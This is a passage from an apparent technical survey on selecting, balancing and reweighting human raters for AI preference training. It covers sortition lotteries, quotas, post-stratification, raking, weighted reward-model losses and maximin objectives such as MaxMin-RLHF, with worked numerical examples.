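Older algorithms did not control each volunteer's overall chance of selection. LEGACY, for example, which the Sortition Foundation in Britain used, fills the seats one at a time. At each step it picks at random among the people who seem unlikely to cause a quota violation later. It usually finds a panel that meets the quotas.

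Flanigan and colleagues designed LEXIMIN to control those chances. It calculates a lottery over complete panels that satisfy the quotas, then draws one panel. The lottery makes the lowest selection chance of any volunteer as high as possible. If several lotteries achieve this, LEXIMIN chooses the one with the highest second-lowest chance, and so on.

They illustrate the difference with a three-seat panel chosen from five volunteers. Alice and Ciara are young women, Dan is a young man, Bob is an old man and Ella is an old woman. The panel must have two young people, one old person and at least one member of each gender. Five possible panels meet these quotas.

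| Panel | Probability under LEGACY | Probability under LEXIMIN |
|---|---|---|
| Alice, Bob, Ciara | 1/6 | 1/3 |
| Alice, Bob, Dan | 1/4 | 1/12 |
| Bob, Ciara, Dan | 1/4 | 1/12 |
| Alice, Dan, Ella | 1/6 | 1/4 |
| Ciara, Dan, Ella | 1/6 | 1/4 |

A volunteer's chance of selection is the sum of the probabilities of the panels that include them. Under LEGACY, Bob has a chance of 2/3 and Ella 1/3, although they compete for the same seat. LEXIMIN gives them 1/2 each, the highest possible minimum when two people share one seat. The three young volunteers share two seats and have a chance of 2/3 each.

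Real assemblies have far too many valid panels to list. LEXIMIN starts with a few, calculates the fairest lottery over them, and searches for the panel that would most improve it. It adds that panel and repeats until no further panel would help. The list can stay short because, with n volunteers, some optimal lottery uses at most n + 1 panels.

### How earlier lotteries excluded people

The team compared the two algorithms on data from ten citizens' assemblies in Europe and North America. The table shows five of them. The average chance is the number of seats divided by the number of volunteers, and the figures for LEGACY are upper bounds.

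| Organiser | Volunteers | Seats | Average chance | Lowest chance, LEGACY | Lowest chance, LEXIMIN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sortition Foundation | 1,727 | 110 | 6.4% | 0.03% | 2.6% |
| Center for Climate Assemblies | 825 | 75 | 9.1% | 0.03% | 2.4% |
| Healthy Democracy | 239 | 30 | 12.6% | 0.09% | 5.1% |
| Nexus | 342 | 170 | 49.7% | 2.24% | 32.5% |
| MASS LBP | 70 | 24 | 34.3% | 14.9% | 20.0% |

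In nine of the ten assemblies, LEGACY left some volunteers with almost no chance of being selected. The exception was the MASS LBP panel, which had loose quotas. In the median assembly, 46% of volunteers had a lower chance under LEGACY than any volunteer had under LEXIMIN.

The people whom LEGACY almost never selected tended to have several over-represented traits at once. A rough calculation by Flanigan and colleagues showed that these people could not volunteer often enough to even out their overall chance of serving. The lowest chance of selection was typically less than a hundredth of the average, so they would have to accept invitations 100 times as often as the average person, which is impossible when the average response rate is 2% to 5%. A developer who used LEGACY to choose raters could exclude people with unusual opinions simply because they belonged to several over-represented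 groups.

By June 2021, the Sortition Foundation had used LEXIMIN to select more than 40 panels. But LEXIMIN's panels can be unrepresentative on traits without quotas. In *Maximally Random Sortition*, De Azevedo and Gölz (2026) studied 86 real assembly lotteries, removing the quotas for one attribute at a time and checking how often the panels still met those quotas by chance. In many cases, none of the panels in LEXIMIN's lottery met them, because the lottery included only a small selection of the possible panels.

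Their alternative, MaxEntropy, makes every panel that meets the quotas equally likely. This is equivalent to drawing whole panels at random until one meets the quotas. MaxEntropy produced more varied panels than LEXIMIN but gave some volunteers a lower chance of selection. Across 47 assemblies, the lowest chance averaged 3.4%, compared with 8.0% under LEXIMIN. A third method aims for LEXIMIN's individual chances and otherwise makes the lottery as random as possible. It recovered nearly all the variety, but produced results within the time limit for only 48 of the 86 assemblies. Developers cannot set quotas for every trait that affects people's preferences, so this method is probably the best choice when it is fast enough.

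### The running example as a lottery

Suppose the 800 people from group A and the 200 from group B have signed up as raters but haven't judged anything yet. Group B should have 40% of the seats, so the largest possible panel has 200/0.4 = 500 members. All 200 B volunteers get a seat, and a lottery chooses 300 of the 800 A volunteers, giving each a 37.5% chance. The other 500 A volunteers don't take part.

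*Near-Optimal Dropout-Robust Sortition* (2025) calls a lottery (α, β)-equal if every volunteer's chance lies between α and β. This one is (0.375, 1)-equal, and no algorithm could raise the lower figure, because 800 people share 300 seats. In general, with one set of non-overlapping groups, the largest panel is the smallest value of

(volunteers in the group) / (the group's target share)

across all groups. The group that is scarcest relative to its target therefore limits everybody else. Recruiting about 333 more people from B would allow all 800 A volunteers to take part.

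On average, the panel contains 195 supporters of X from A and 40 from B, which gives the correct 47%. But about one 500-person panel in a hundred would have a majority for X, as would about one in five 100-person panels split 60 to 40. Correct shares remove the bias in the average, but a small panel can still produce the wrong majority, which training then amplifies.

Turning away 500 volunteers costs little if the developer holds the lottery before paying anyone to judge. Turning them away after they have finished the work is much more wasteful, and the developer could reweight their judgments instead. The guaranteed seats for B also give A volunteers a reason to lie about their group. *Fair, Manipulation-Robust, and Transparent Sortition* (2024) warns that a well-chosen lie can raise a volunteer's chance of selection under LEXIMIN to 100%.

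### Recruiting extra people from small groups

If a group makes up 2% of a 1,000-person panel, it has 20 members. When they split evenly on a question, the 95% margin of error is about 22 percentage points. With 200 members, it would be about 7. Recruiting more people from a group than its share requires is called oversampling. Each of their judgments then needs less weight, unless the group is also meant to have more influence.

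In *Whose View of Safety?*, Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025) oversampled small groups to build DIVE, a Google DeepMind dataset of judgments about harmful AI-generated images. They combined two genders, three age bands and five ethnic categories into 30 groups, and recruited 23 to 25 people for each through Prolific. After they excluded low-quality raters, 637 remained. A proportional sample of 637 would have included about three people from a group that makes up 0.5% of the population.

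With larger groups, the team could see differences that broad categories would have hidden. They divided the agreement among a group's members by their agreement with everyone else, so a value above 1 means that members agree with one another more than with outsiders. The score was 1.12 for Black raters overall, 1.39 for those aged 18 to 27 and 1.06 for those aged 44 and over. A quota for Black raters that didn't specify age could therefore produce quite different judgments depending on who filled it. Because all 30 groups are the same size, an unweighted average of the DIVE ratings doesn't describe any real population.

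### Quotas for each item

A pool with the right shares overall can still have the wrong shares on a particular question. Suppose group A supplies 60% of all judgments but 90% of those comparing X and Y. X then wins that comparison with 60.5%. To prevent this, a developer can set quotas for each item as well as for the pool. With five raters per item, three would come from A and two from B. With three raters per item, the developer could use two from A on four items out of five and one from A on the fifth, which also averages 60%.

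In DIVE, Rastogi and colleagues distributed all 1,000 items among the raters within each of the 30 groups. Each person judged about 50, and every item received ratings from at least 20 of the groups. For questions that concern one community, a developer may want a different mix. *ModelCitizens* (2025), a project on online safety, used Prolific's records to divide its American raters into an ingroup and an outgroup so it could collect judgments from both.

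Some projects have very few raters in each group. In *Pluralis v0.1* (2026), a multilingual safety benchmark, three bilingual raters with local experience judge each answer. Its Indian pool had four raters each for Tamil, Hindi and Indian English. Local raters can recognise an offence or a legal risk that outsiders would overlook, but four people are too few to show how opinion is divided among Hindi speakers.

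### How Meta recruited for Community Alignment

The Community Alignment project shows that quotas are hard to fill even with plenty of money. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* explains that Meta gave a data-labelling company target shares for age, gender, education and ethnicity in five countries. The target population was each country's users of generative AI, not all its adults. No figures existed for the ethnicity of these users, so the team used national statistics or rough substitutes, such as immigrant status in France.

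The company could usually invite the right mix of people, but those who completed the work were a different mix. Men made up 69% of the Indian raters. People over 55 struggled with the software and needed help by video call. The instructions and quality checks were in English, so all raters had to know some English, which probably made it harder to find people with less education. A few months after the first round, Meta ran a second one aimed at the groups it had missed. The team then used the selection algorithm of Flanigan and colleagues to pick a balanced subset for each country.

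| Country | All raters | Balanced subset | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | 703 | 575 | 82% |
| France | 505 | 225 | 45% |
| India | 1,192 | 775 | 65% |
| Italy | 531 | 290 | 55% |
| United States | 672 | 350 | 52% |

The subsets match the targets for age, gender and ethnicity to within five percentage points, except for people over 55 in France and Italy, where the gap is up to ten. Meta's team gave up on balancing education. In the American subset, about 77% of raters had at least a post-secondary degree and only 9% had gone no further than secondary school. Meta's experience suggests that developers should count completed judgments, not invitations, towards a quota, and test the software on the people who are hardest to recruit before the main round begins.

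### Minority views that quotas don't protect

Quotas help a minority view when its supporters are concentrated in a group that would otherwise have too few seats. If a view is equally common in every group, quotas make no difference to its expected share of the panel. Quotas also can't guarantee a place for dissenters within a group. If a fifth of B's volunteers prefer X and B's four seats on a ten-person panel are drawn by lot, there is a 41% chance that none of the four prefers X.

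Much disagreement occurs within groups. Before building Community Alignment, Meta's researchers surveyed 15,000 people in the same five countries about answers to everyday prompts. They scored each person's choices on two scales, one from traditional to secular values and the other from security to self-expression. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* reports wide variation within every country, but these scales didn't explain differences between countries. A panel that met its national quotas exactly could therefore still miss most of the disagreement about such prompts.

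Balancing demographic traits may not balance opinions. Among all the American raters in Community Alignment, 33% described themselves as left-leaning and 17% as right-leaning. The gap was slightly wider in the balanced subset, at 34% and 15%. The team recorded political orientation but set no target for it. A quota for politics is possible but would require reliable population figures and honest answers from raters.

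Even a well-chosen panel can judge only the answers it sees. When the researchers generated four answers to an everyday prompt in the usual way, only 15% of the sets, on average, included one that expressed traditional values, so raters who wanted such an answer usually couldn't show it. Asking the model to write four answers that reflected diverse values raised the figure to 60%. Developers should therefore check the range of answers before concluding that a group has no distinctive preferences.

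The hardest people to account for are those who never volunteer. Equality by Lot's *Putting the practice of sortition on firmer foundations* (2021), a blog post about the Nature study, objects that quotas only "supposedly" compensate for an unrepresentative group of volunteers. The objection is sound, because quotas set how many seats each group gets but not which of its members volunteer. Suppose that one in 20 members of group B volunteers, and that 20% of those volunteers prefer X, compared with 50% of the members who don't volunteer. Support for X in B is then 48.5%, and if A's volunteers are typical of A, support in the whole population is 58.4%. A panel that meets every quota would still show only 47% support.

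## Reweighting judgments already collected

A developer who has already paid all 1,000 raters in the running example can correct the group shares without discarding the work of 500 of them. Reweighting keeps every judgment but multiplies each by a factor, so that the groups count in the intended proportions. It costs very little, but it can't add the views of people who never took part.

### Calculating the weights

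The first step is to give each person the same total influence by dividing the weight of each judgment by the number of judgments that person gave. Each judgment from someone who made 200 comparisons then has a weight of 1/200, and each judgment from someone who made ten has a weight of 1/10. If a developer skips this step and corrects only the group totals, a few prolific raters will dominate each group. But equal influence per person also means that someone who made only one careless comparison counts as much as someone who made 200 comparisons, so it makes sense to require a minimum number of judgments per rater.

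The second step is to weight the groups. Eckman, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning NLP Models with Target Population Perspectives using PAIR*, take the standard formula from survey research, which gives each member of a group the weight

(group's share of the target population) / (group's share of the pool).

Survey researchers call this post-stratification. In the example, each member of group A gets a weight of 0.60/0.80 = 0.75, and each member of group B gets a weight of 0.40/0.20 = 2.

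| | Prefer X | Prefer Y | Weight | Weighted X | Weighted Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 520 | 280 | 0.75 | 390 | 210 |
| Group B | 40 | 160 | 2 | 80 | 320 |
| Total | 560 | 440 | | 470 | 530 |

Support for X falls from 56% to 47%, its true level in the target population. If a member of B had made 50 comparisons instead of one, each comparison would have a weight of 2/50 = 0.04.

The weights are only as accurate as the population figures used to calculate them. *Diagnosing the Demographic Distributions of LLM-Based Synthetic Persona Data* (Song and Hong, 2026) compared the mix of sex, age and province in a million synthetic Korean profiles with official statistics. The largest possible error in any subgroup's share was 1.8 percentage points against the resident register of April 2026, but 0.6 against the 2024 census of Korean nationals. The register, unlike the census, includes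 Koreans living abroad. Developers should therefore record which statistics they used and their date.

### Raking, when only the totals are known

Post-stratifying on several attributes at once requires the population share of every combination and at least one rater in each. Raking requires only the population totals for each attribute separately, and *Logistic Regression Equivalent Weights for Survey Inference* (2026) points out that this avoids empty cells, the combinations with no raters. The developer scales the weights to match the totals for the first attribute, then for the second. Each adjustment slightly disturbs the earlier match, so the developer repeats the cycle until all the totals match.

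Suppose 65% of the target population has no degree, compared with 35% of the pool. The table shows the total weight of each combination at each stage.

| | A, degree | A, no degree | B, degree | B, no degree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raters in the pool | 500 | 300 | 150 | 50 |
| After matching the groups | 375 | 225 | 300 | 100 |
| After matching education | 194 | 450 | 156 | 200 |
| After repeating until stable | 178 | 422 | 172 | 228 |
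| Final weight per rater | 0.36 | 1.41 | 1.15 | 4.55 |

The final totals are 600 for A and 400 for B, with 350 for graduates and 650 for everyone else. But raking carries over the pool's relationship between group and education. If that relationship is different in the population, the four combinations will have the wrong shares even though every total is right. *Making Online Polls More Accurate* (2025) describes multilevel calibration, a refinement that also approximately balances the combinations, giving priority to the simplest ones.

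### What the weights cost

Weighting makes a result depend more heavily on some raters than on others, which makes it less precise. A formula by the survey statistician Leslie Kish gives the effective sample size, the number of equally weighted raters that would be about as informative:

effective sample size = (sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights).

For the two-group example, the effective sample size is 1,000² / (800 × 0.75² + 200 × 2²) = 800. The quota panel in the previous section had 500 equally weighted members, so its effective sample size was 500. Reweighting is therefore the better choice once the judgments exist. It gives a 95% margin of error of about 3.5 percentage points instead of 4.4, and the result does not depend on who happens to be drawn for the panel. Weighting on more attributes usually makes the weights less equal, which lowers the effective sample size.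 For the raked weights in the table above, it is about 530.

Reweighting reduces precision much more when a group has very few raters. Suppose B supplied only 20 of the 1,000 raters. Each would need a weight of 20, and the effective sample size would drop to about 120. Each would carry 2% of the total weight, so if two of them switched from Y to X, support for X would rise from 47% to 51% and X would win.

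Developers can guard against this by capping extreme weights, which is called clipping. With a cap of 5, the effective sample size recovers to about 565, but B's share of the total weight drops from 40% to 14%, and X wins with 59%. Clipping makes the result steadier by moving it back towards that of the raw pool, so the group that reweighting was supposed to help loses influence.

It can still reduce the total error when the weights are very uneven. *Optimizing importance weighting in the presence of sub-population shifts* (2024) shows that the standard weights are often not the most accurate for a finite dataset, and estimates better ones from the data. Another common compromise is to take the square root of each weight. With the original 200 raters from B, this would leave X ahead with 52%. A developer who softens the weights in any of these ways should publish each group's resulting share,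 because these will differ from the target shares.

### Putting the weights into training

In the reward model's loss, each comparison's term is multiplied by its weight:

loss = − Σ (g/N) × log σ(r(preferred answer) − r(rejected answer)),

where g is the group weight of the rater and N is the number of judgments that rater gave. The weighted loss for DPO has the same form.

*Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels* (2026) derives what such weights do to the optimum. Let q be the share of raters who prefer X, and let g₊ and g₋ be the average weights of those who prefer X and Y. Setting the derivative of the loss to zero gives a score difference of

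log(q / (1 − q)) + log(g₊ / g₋).

The first term is the unweighted result, and the second is the adjustment from weighting. In the example, X's supporters have an average weight of 470/560 = 0.84 and Y's have an average weight of 530/440 = 1.20. The score difference is 0.24 − 0.36 = −0.12, the same difference that a population with 47% support for X would produce.

A developer can copy judgments instead of changing the loss. Three copies of each judgment from A and eight of each from B give the same ratio as weights of 0.75 and 2. Eckman and colleagues tested copying in a simulation with 3,000 tweets. They created two equally common types of rater, one more likely to call a tweet offensive, and then removed half of that type's judgments. A classifier trained on the remaining judgments mispredicted the share of raters who would call a tweet offensive, and the error grew with the difference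 between the two types. Copying the remaining judgments of the under-represented type removed nearly all of that error.

However, the classifier's accuracy on yes-or-no verdicts barely changed whichever pool they used, so a developer who checked only whether a model picked the majority's answer would have missed the problem. Copying also did not help with hate speech across the full set of tweets, perhaps because so few raters had reported any, but it seemed to help on the tweets raters disagreed about most.

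### Why the weights can fade

Weights can sometimes lose their effect as a large neural network trains. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained networks to tell cats from dogs, with weights that made one class count up to 256 times as much as the other. The weights made a large difference early on, but after enough passes through the data, networks with very different weights labelled about the same share of new images as dogs. The same happened when they trained the language model BERT to recognise paraphrases, but with the most extreme weights it took more than 100 passes, and developers usually make three or four.

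Weights affect which training examples a model gets wrong, so they lose this effect when a network can fit every example. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021) later worked out the theory behind this observation in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, and *Thumb on the Scale* (2025) summarises earlier evidence that weights affect larger models less than smaller ones.

The early effect can still be useful. Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026), in *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, trained a small network on images of four digits, with 100 examples of two of them and ten of the others. Without weights, the network learned to separate the two common digits by step 40 but took until step 183 to separate the rare ones. With weights, it had made balanced progress on all four by step 70. Their simplified mathematical model of training reaches the same end point with or without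 weights.

In preference training, the risk that weights will have little effect depends on how many people judge each comparison. If 1,000 people judge the same pair and disagree, no score can agree with all of them, so the weights determine the final score. But if each pair has only one rater, as most did for InstructGPT, a large network can memorise every choice, and the weights then affect mainly how soon it learns each one. Training for only a few passes reduces this risk, as does penalising large parameters, though Byrd and Lipton found that the effect of the weights then depends on the strength of the penalty, which makes the weights hard to set. Leaving out some examples of one class did change what their networks learned, which suggests that quota panels may have an advantage over weights.

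Two recent studies suggest that weighting changes reward models in practice. *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (2026) improved Bradley–Terry reward models by weighting human preference data from a mixture of sources. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) calculated a separate weight for each training pair and retrained a reward model so that it relied less on superficial features of the answers. Both used weights to make the reward model better at its task, but neither used them to make the raters representative of a population.

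### Hard and soft panels

Sana, Wu and Wells tested demographic weights directly. Using the PRISM data and the quotas for American adults described in the previous section, they ran LEXIMIN to produce a lottery over the panels that met those quotas. Their Hard Panel method draws one panel from this lottery and trains only on its members' judgments. Their Soft Panel method keeps everyone and weights each rater by their chance of being drawn. In both methods, they divided each person's weight by the number of comparisons that person had supplied.

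They also prove that the two training objectives are the same on average. Let Lᵢ be the average loss on rater i's comparisons, πᵢ the rater's chance of selection, and k the size of the panel. The Hard Panel's loss is the sum of Lᵢ over its members, divided by k. Each rater is a member with probability πᵢ, so the average over all possible panels is

(1/k) Σ πᵢLᵢ,

where the sum now covers the whole pool. The selection chances add up to k, because every panel has k members. The expression is therefore the weighted average that defines the Soft Panel. In the running example, the lottery gave A volunteers a chance of 0.375 and B volunteers a chance of 1. These are in the same ratio as 0.75 and 2, so with a single attribute the Soft Panel is simply post-stratification.

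The team trained Llama models of three sizes by DPO, starting from versions without chat training. For comparison, it also trained models on the full pool without weights and on US-Rep, PRISM's own representative American sample. The test used the 75-clause constitution from Collective Constitutional AI, which about 1,000 American adults helped write. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 wrote 40 questions for each clause, then ranked the models' answers to all 3,000 questions five times each, in random order. The table gives the results for the largest model size, eight billion parameters. Each model's score is the average number of the other four models it beat. All four trained models had the same number of updates, so the number of passes over the data depends on the size of each dataset.

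| Training data | Raters | Pairs | Passes over the data | Score (0 to 4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard Panel | 145 | 5,737 | about 20 | 2.46 |
| US-Rep | 230 | 9,541 | about 12 | 2.12 |
| Soft Panel | 1,394 | 57,750 | 2 | 2.01 |
| Full pool | 1,394 | 57,750 | 2 | 1.93 |
| No preference training | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.49 |

In direct comparisons, the Hard Panel model beat the full-pool model 61.8% of the time, and the Soft Panel model beat it 52.0% of the time. The order was the same for the two smaller models. The Soft Panel's lead over the full pool was small but grew with model size, from 0.04 points at one billion parameters to 0.08 at eight billion.

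### Why the smaller panel did better

If the two objectives coincide, it is unclear why a tenth of the data produced a much better score. Sana and colleagues suggest that LEXIMIN gives people with rare combinations of traits a fair chance and treats similar people alike. That might explain why the Hard Panel beat US-Rep, but not why it beat the Soft Panel, because both panels use the same lottery.

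The proof is about an average over all possible panels, but the team trained on only one. Those 145 people may have happened to agree with the constitution more than most panels would. The published confidence intervals don't rule this out, because they include variation in the judge's rankings but not variation between panels. The team could check this by training on ten panels from the same lottery.

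The number of passes through the data is probably a more important difference. The ranking in the table follows it, apart from the tie between the Soft Panel and the full pool. All the models started without chat training, so extra passes may have taught them to give more polished answers. The team noticed that the smaller datasets had changed the models more, and retrained the Hard Panel and US-Rep models with fewer updates to match. The order stayed the same and the gaps shrank slightly. But the Hard Panel model had still gone through its data about 12 times and the Soft Panel model only twice. A better control would be a model trained on judgments from 145 raters chosen without quotas, with the same number of passes. If that model also beat the full pool by a wide margin, representativeness would not be the main cause.

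The Soft Panel's weighting may also have had less effect than intended. The team divided each batch's weighted loss by the batch's total weight to keep the updates a steady size, so a batch containing only low-weight raters moves the model as far as one containing only high-weight raters. In the two-group example, this would reduce B's share of the influence from 40% to about 39% with batches of 32 comparisons, and to 33% with batches of four. The reduction could be larger in the study, because its weights also reflect how many comparisons each person made and are probably much more uneven than 0.75 and 2. Fading seems a less likely explanation, since the Soft Panel model made only two passes over the data.

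Even the Soft Panel's two-point advantage may not come from demographic reweighting. The full-pool model weighted every comparison equally, so raters who made more comparisons had more influence. The Soft Panel corrected both this and the group shares, and the study doesn't separate the effects of the two corrections.

The test has limits. The judge was a language model, and although its five rankings usually agreed, that consistency doesn't show that Americans would agree with it. Most of the panellists came from outside PRISM's American sample, and their views may differ from those of Americans with the same traits. A constitution also contains only what its participants approved, so it is a poor test of how well a model serves people with minority views.

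A later version of the study, *Pluralistic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, adds a second preference dataset and describes the correction as "useful but dataset-dependent". The Hard Panel still gives the best result on PRISM. The Soft Panel is more competitive when choosing a panel would discard a lot of better data, as one would expect from the effective sample sizes. This makes the Soft Panel the more sensible starting point for a developer with good judgments from a skewed pool.

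### How well demographics predict preferences

Demographic weights correct the preferences in a pool only if demographic traits are related to those preferences. Pollsters have tested this by comparing weighted surveys with reliable government statistics. Pew Research Center's *For Weighting Online Opt-In Samples, What Matters Most?* used more than 30,000 interviews with people who had signed up for online surveys, much as raters do. The unweighted results were wrong by an average of 8.4 percentage points across 24 questions, and the best weighting method only reduced this to about 6.

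The choice of attributes mattered more than the statistical method. More complicated methods improved on raking by at most 0.3 points, while adding political attributes, such as party and voter registration, to the basic demographic attributes gave an improvement of 1.4 points. On political engagement, where the raw error was 22.3 points, demographic weights removed 2.9 points and adding political attributes removed another 8.8. Quadrupling the sample from 2,000 to 8,000 made almost no difference. Pew Research Center also cites two earlier comparisons in which demographic weights often barely reduced the error and sometimes increased it.

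Raters' backgrounds affect their judgments of AI. In the study by Ali and colleagues, men rated the same answers as 18% less toxic than women did, and Black participants rated them as 44% more emotionally aware than White participants did. Models trained on different groups' ratings then behaved differently, as the first section described. Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026), in *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, had 23,404 people in Britain and the United States compare 28 models, and weighted the results to match census figures. A model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by an average of 2.8 places, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. One model from the French company Mistral came first among Americans under 35 and fifth among those aged 55 and over. In Britain it came second in the younger group and tenth in the older one.

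But people within a group also disagree a great deal. Ali and colleagues measured agreement about toxicity on a scale where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement within groups ranged from 0.33 among conservatives to 0.44 among Black raters. Only seven of the 20 combinations of trait and type of rating they examined showed a clear difference between groups. The relevant trait also varies with the question. *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift* (2024) cites evidence that race helps to predict disagreement about hate speech but gender and education don't. In *When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?* (2023), Black raters scored Reddit comments 0.29 points more offensive than White raters did on a five-point scale, while the difference between women and men was close to zero.

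*Beyond Demographics* (Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues, 2025) combined five datasets, in which 2,614 people gave 147,297 ratings of qualities such as politeness and offensiveness, and trained a language model to predict each person's rating. Adding the rater's age, gender, race and education to the text improved predictions somewhat. Adding an identification number for each rater helped much more, and including demographics as well then made almost no difference. For people who were not in the training data, demographics gave no useful improvement over the text alone. The earlier gains came mostly from raters whose unusual combinations of traits identified them individually. *Everyone's Voice Matters* (2023) similarly found that demographics without the text poorly predicted whether raters would disagree.

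Demographic weights can still be useful despite these results, because a trait that predicts individuals poorly can still separate the averages of groups. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) reports that political views explain about 10% of the variation in Americans' attitudes to gender roles and 1.5% of the variation in their confidence in banks. If two groups make up 60% and 40% of the population, and group membership explains only 1% of the variation in answers to a yes-or-no question, the groups' averages still differ by about ten percentage points. If the larger group makes up 80% of the pool, correcting its share to 60% would move the result by about two points. That shift hardly matters unless opinion is almost evenly divided, in which case it could decide which answer the trained model usually gives.

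Simulated raters are a poor substitute for missing ones. In the language models tested in *When Synthetic Users Fail*, political views appeared to explain 60% to 69% of the variation in attitudes to gender roles. A developer who used such models to represent a group would add a stereotyped version of it, with most of its internal disagreement removed.

### When reweighting helps a minority view

With two groups, reweighting changes the measured support for a view by

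(change in one group's share) × (difference in support between that group and the other).

For X, this is (0.60 − 0.80) × (0.65 − 0.20) = −9 percentage points. As with quotas, weighting raises a minority view's share only if the view is more common in the under-represented group. X is more common in the over-represented group, so its share falls. If a view is equally common in both groups, weighting only makes the result less precise.

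This makes it possible to estimate when weighting is worth the loss of precision. With 200 raters from B, weighting gives a more accurate result on average if A and B differ by more than about four percentage points, and with 20 raters the threshold rises to about 11 points. The difference on X is well above both thresholds. But with only 20 raters from B, about one pool in five would by chance include enough of B's X supporters to give X a weighted majority. Weighting is still better than using the raw pool, in which X would have 64%, but the resulting lead is too narrow and uncertain to train a model on.

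Careless raters are a different problem, because recruiting more people doesn't remove their effect. Suppose half of B's raters choose at random, perhaps because they find the instructions hard to follow. Measured support for X in B rises from 20% to 35%. This adds three points to X's total in the raw pool but six after reweighting, which takes the reweighted total from 47% to 53%. Reweighting gives extra weight to the random choices as well as to B's views, and the random choices raise support for the answer that B dislikes.

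Weights can also harm small groups in less obvious ways. *Reweighting is not Harmless* (2026) studied weights used for a related purpose, to even out how often a classifier gives positive predictions for different groups. Side effects were strongest in small groups where the predicted event was more common than elsewhere. In one such group, the rate of positive predictions fell from 12.6% to 11.1%.

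One defence is to give less weight to unreliable judgments. Ghafouri and colleagues propose multiplying each judgment's loss by a measure of its validity, such as how consistently the rater answers, as a gentler alternative to removing people. Like removal, this can reduce B's share. The developer can avoid that by comparing raters only with others in their own group, then rescaling the weights to restore each group's target share. In a group of 20, this may leave a few people with most of the group's influence, in which case the developer will have to recruit more.

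## Training for the group the model serves worst

Reweighting sets each group's weight before training starts. A group can have its intended weight and still lose on most questions because other groups outvote it. Some training methods instead adjust the weights during training, giving the most weight to whichever group the model currently serves worst. A group's size then has no direct effect on its weight.

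### The maximin objective

A maximin objective makes the lowest group's score as high as possible. If S_g(π) measures how well the policy π serves group g, training looks for the policy that maximises

min over all groups g of S_g(π).

In the running example, let a group's score be the chance that a random member gets the answer they prefer. If the policy produces X with frequency p, the scores are

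A: 0.65p + 0.35(1 − p) = 0.35 + 0.30p

B: 0.20p + 0.80(1 − p) = 0.80 − 0.60p.

A's score rises with p and B's falls, so the lower of the two is highest where they meet, at p = 0.5. The maximin policy therefore offers X and Y equally often. Each group gets its majority's preferred answer half the time, and both scores are 50%.

The worst-served group isn't always the smaller one. With β at 0.1, training on the raw pool produces X 92% of the time, which gives scores of 63% for A and 25% for B. Training on population shares produces X 23% of the time, and the scores become 42% for A and 66% for B. Maximin training would help B in the first case and A in the second.

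### The sum, Nash welfare and maximin

Maximin is one of several ways to combine people's utilities (how much each person gains from an answer) into a single figure. The usual choice is the sum or average. Nash welfare multiplies the utilities, or equivalently averages their logarithms, so halving one person's utility cancels out doubling another's. The table compares four possible answers for two groups of equal size.

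| Answer | Group 1 | Group 2 | Sum | Product (Nash) | Lowest (maximin) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 4 | **4** | **2** |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| 3 | 5 | 1 | 6 | **5** | 1 |
| 4 | 7 | 0.5 | **7.5** | 3.5 | 0.5 |

Halpern and colleagues use the first two answers to show that the sum can fail to reflect inequality. The two answers have equal sums, but the first has higher Nash welfare. Among all four, the sum picks answer 4, Nash welfare picks answer 3 and maximin picks answer 1. Choosing answer 1 over answer 3 gives the first group three fewer units and the second group one more. Maximin would still choose answer 1 if the second group gained only a hundredth of a unit.

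Nash welfare works only with positive utilities, and its result depends on where zero is set. If everyone's utility for every answer were ten units higher, answer 4 would have the highest product. Multiplying all of one group's utilities by ten wouldn't change the Nash ranking, but it could change the other two.

In the running example, Nash welfare doesn't require groups. If each person's utility is the frequency of the answer they prefer, and p is the frequency of X, the average logarithm of utility is 0.47 log p + 0.53 log(1 − p). This is highest at p = 0.47, so X appears in proportion to its support. A proportional voting rule would give the same result over many similar prompts.

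| Objective | Frequency of X | A's score | B's score | Population average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest average | 0% | 35% | 80% | 53% |
| Nash welfare of individuals | 47% | 49% | 52% | 50.2% |
| Maximin over groups | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

### MaxMin-RLHF

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, brought the maximin idea into preference training. They took it from the egalitarian rule in social choice theory, under which society should raise the utility of its worst-off member. Their method trains a separate reward model for each group and then looks for a single policy that maximises

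min over groups g of (average reward under g's reward model) − β × KL(policy, starting model).

If the developer doesn't know the groups, the method infers them from the raters' judgments, but the developer still has to choose the number of groups. The method starts with one reward model per group. It assigns each rater to the model that best predicts that rater's choices, retrains each model on the judgments of its assigned raters, and repeats both steps until the assignments stop changing. At each step of policy training, the method calculates every group's average reward under the current policy and updates the policy to raise the lowest average, which may belong to a different group at the next step.

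Chakraborty and colleagues also prove that a single reward model must fit some groups badly. With enough data, its predictions match the pooled preferences, so with two groups the error for each is

(1 − its share of the data) × (difference between the groups).

Support for X is 56% in the raw pool, so the prediction is wrong by 0.2 × 45 = 9 percentage points for A and 0.8 × 45 = 36 for B. Their theorem extends this to the trained policy. It gives a lower bound on a group's loss compared with a policy trained for that group alone, and this bound grows as the group's share shrinks and its preferences become more distinctive.

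They call this an impossibility result, but it doesn't show that maximin training avoids the problem, because no single policy can match what two opposed groups would each get from their own model. Maximin changes how the shortfall is divided between the groups. In the running example, it still leaves A 15 points below its best possible score and B 30 points below.

In their first experiment, the team trained GPT-2 to write film reviews for two simulated groups. Four-fifths of the raters wanted positive reviews and one-fifth wanted short ones. Training with a single reward model made the reviews positive but left them long, while MaxMin-RLHF made them both positive and short. This is an easier problem than choosing between X and Y, because one review can satisfy both groups.

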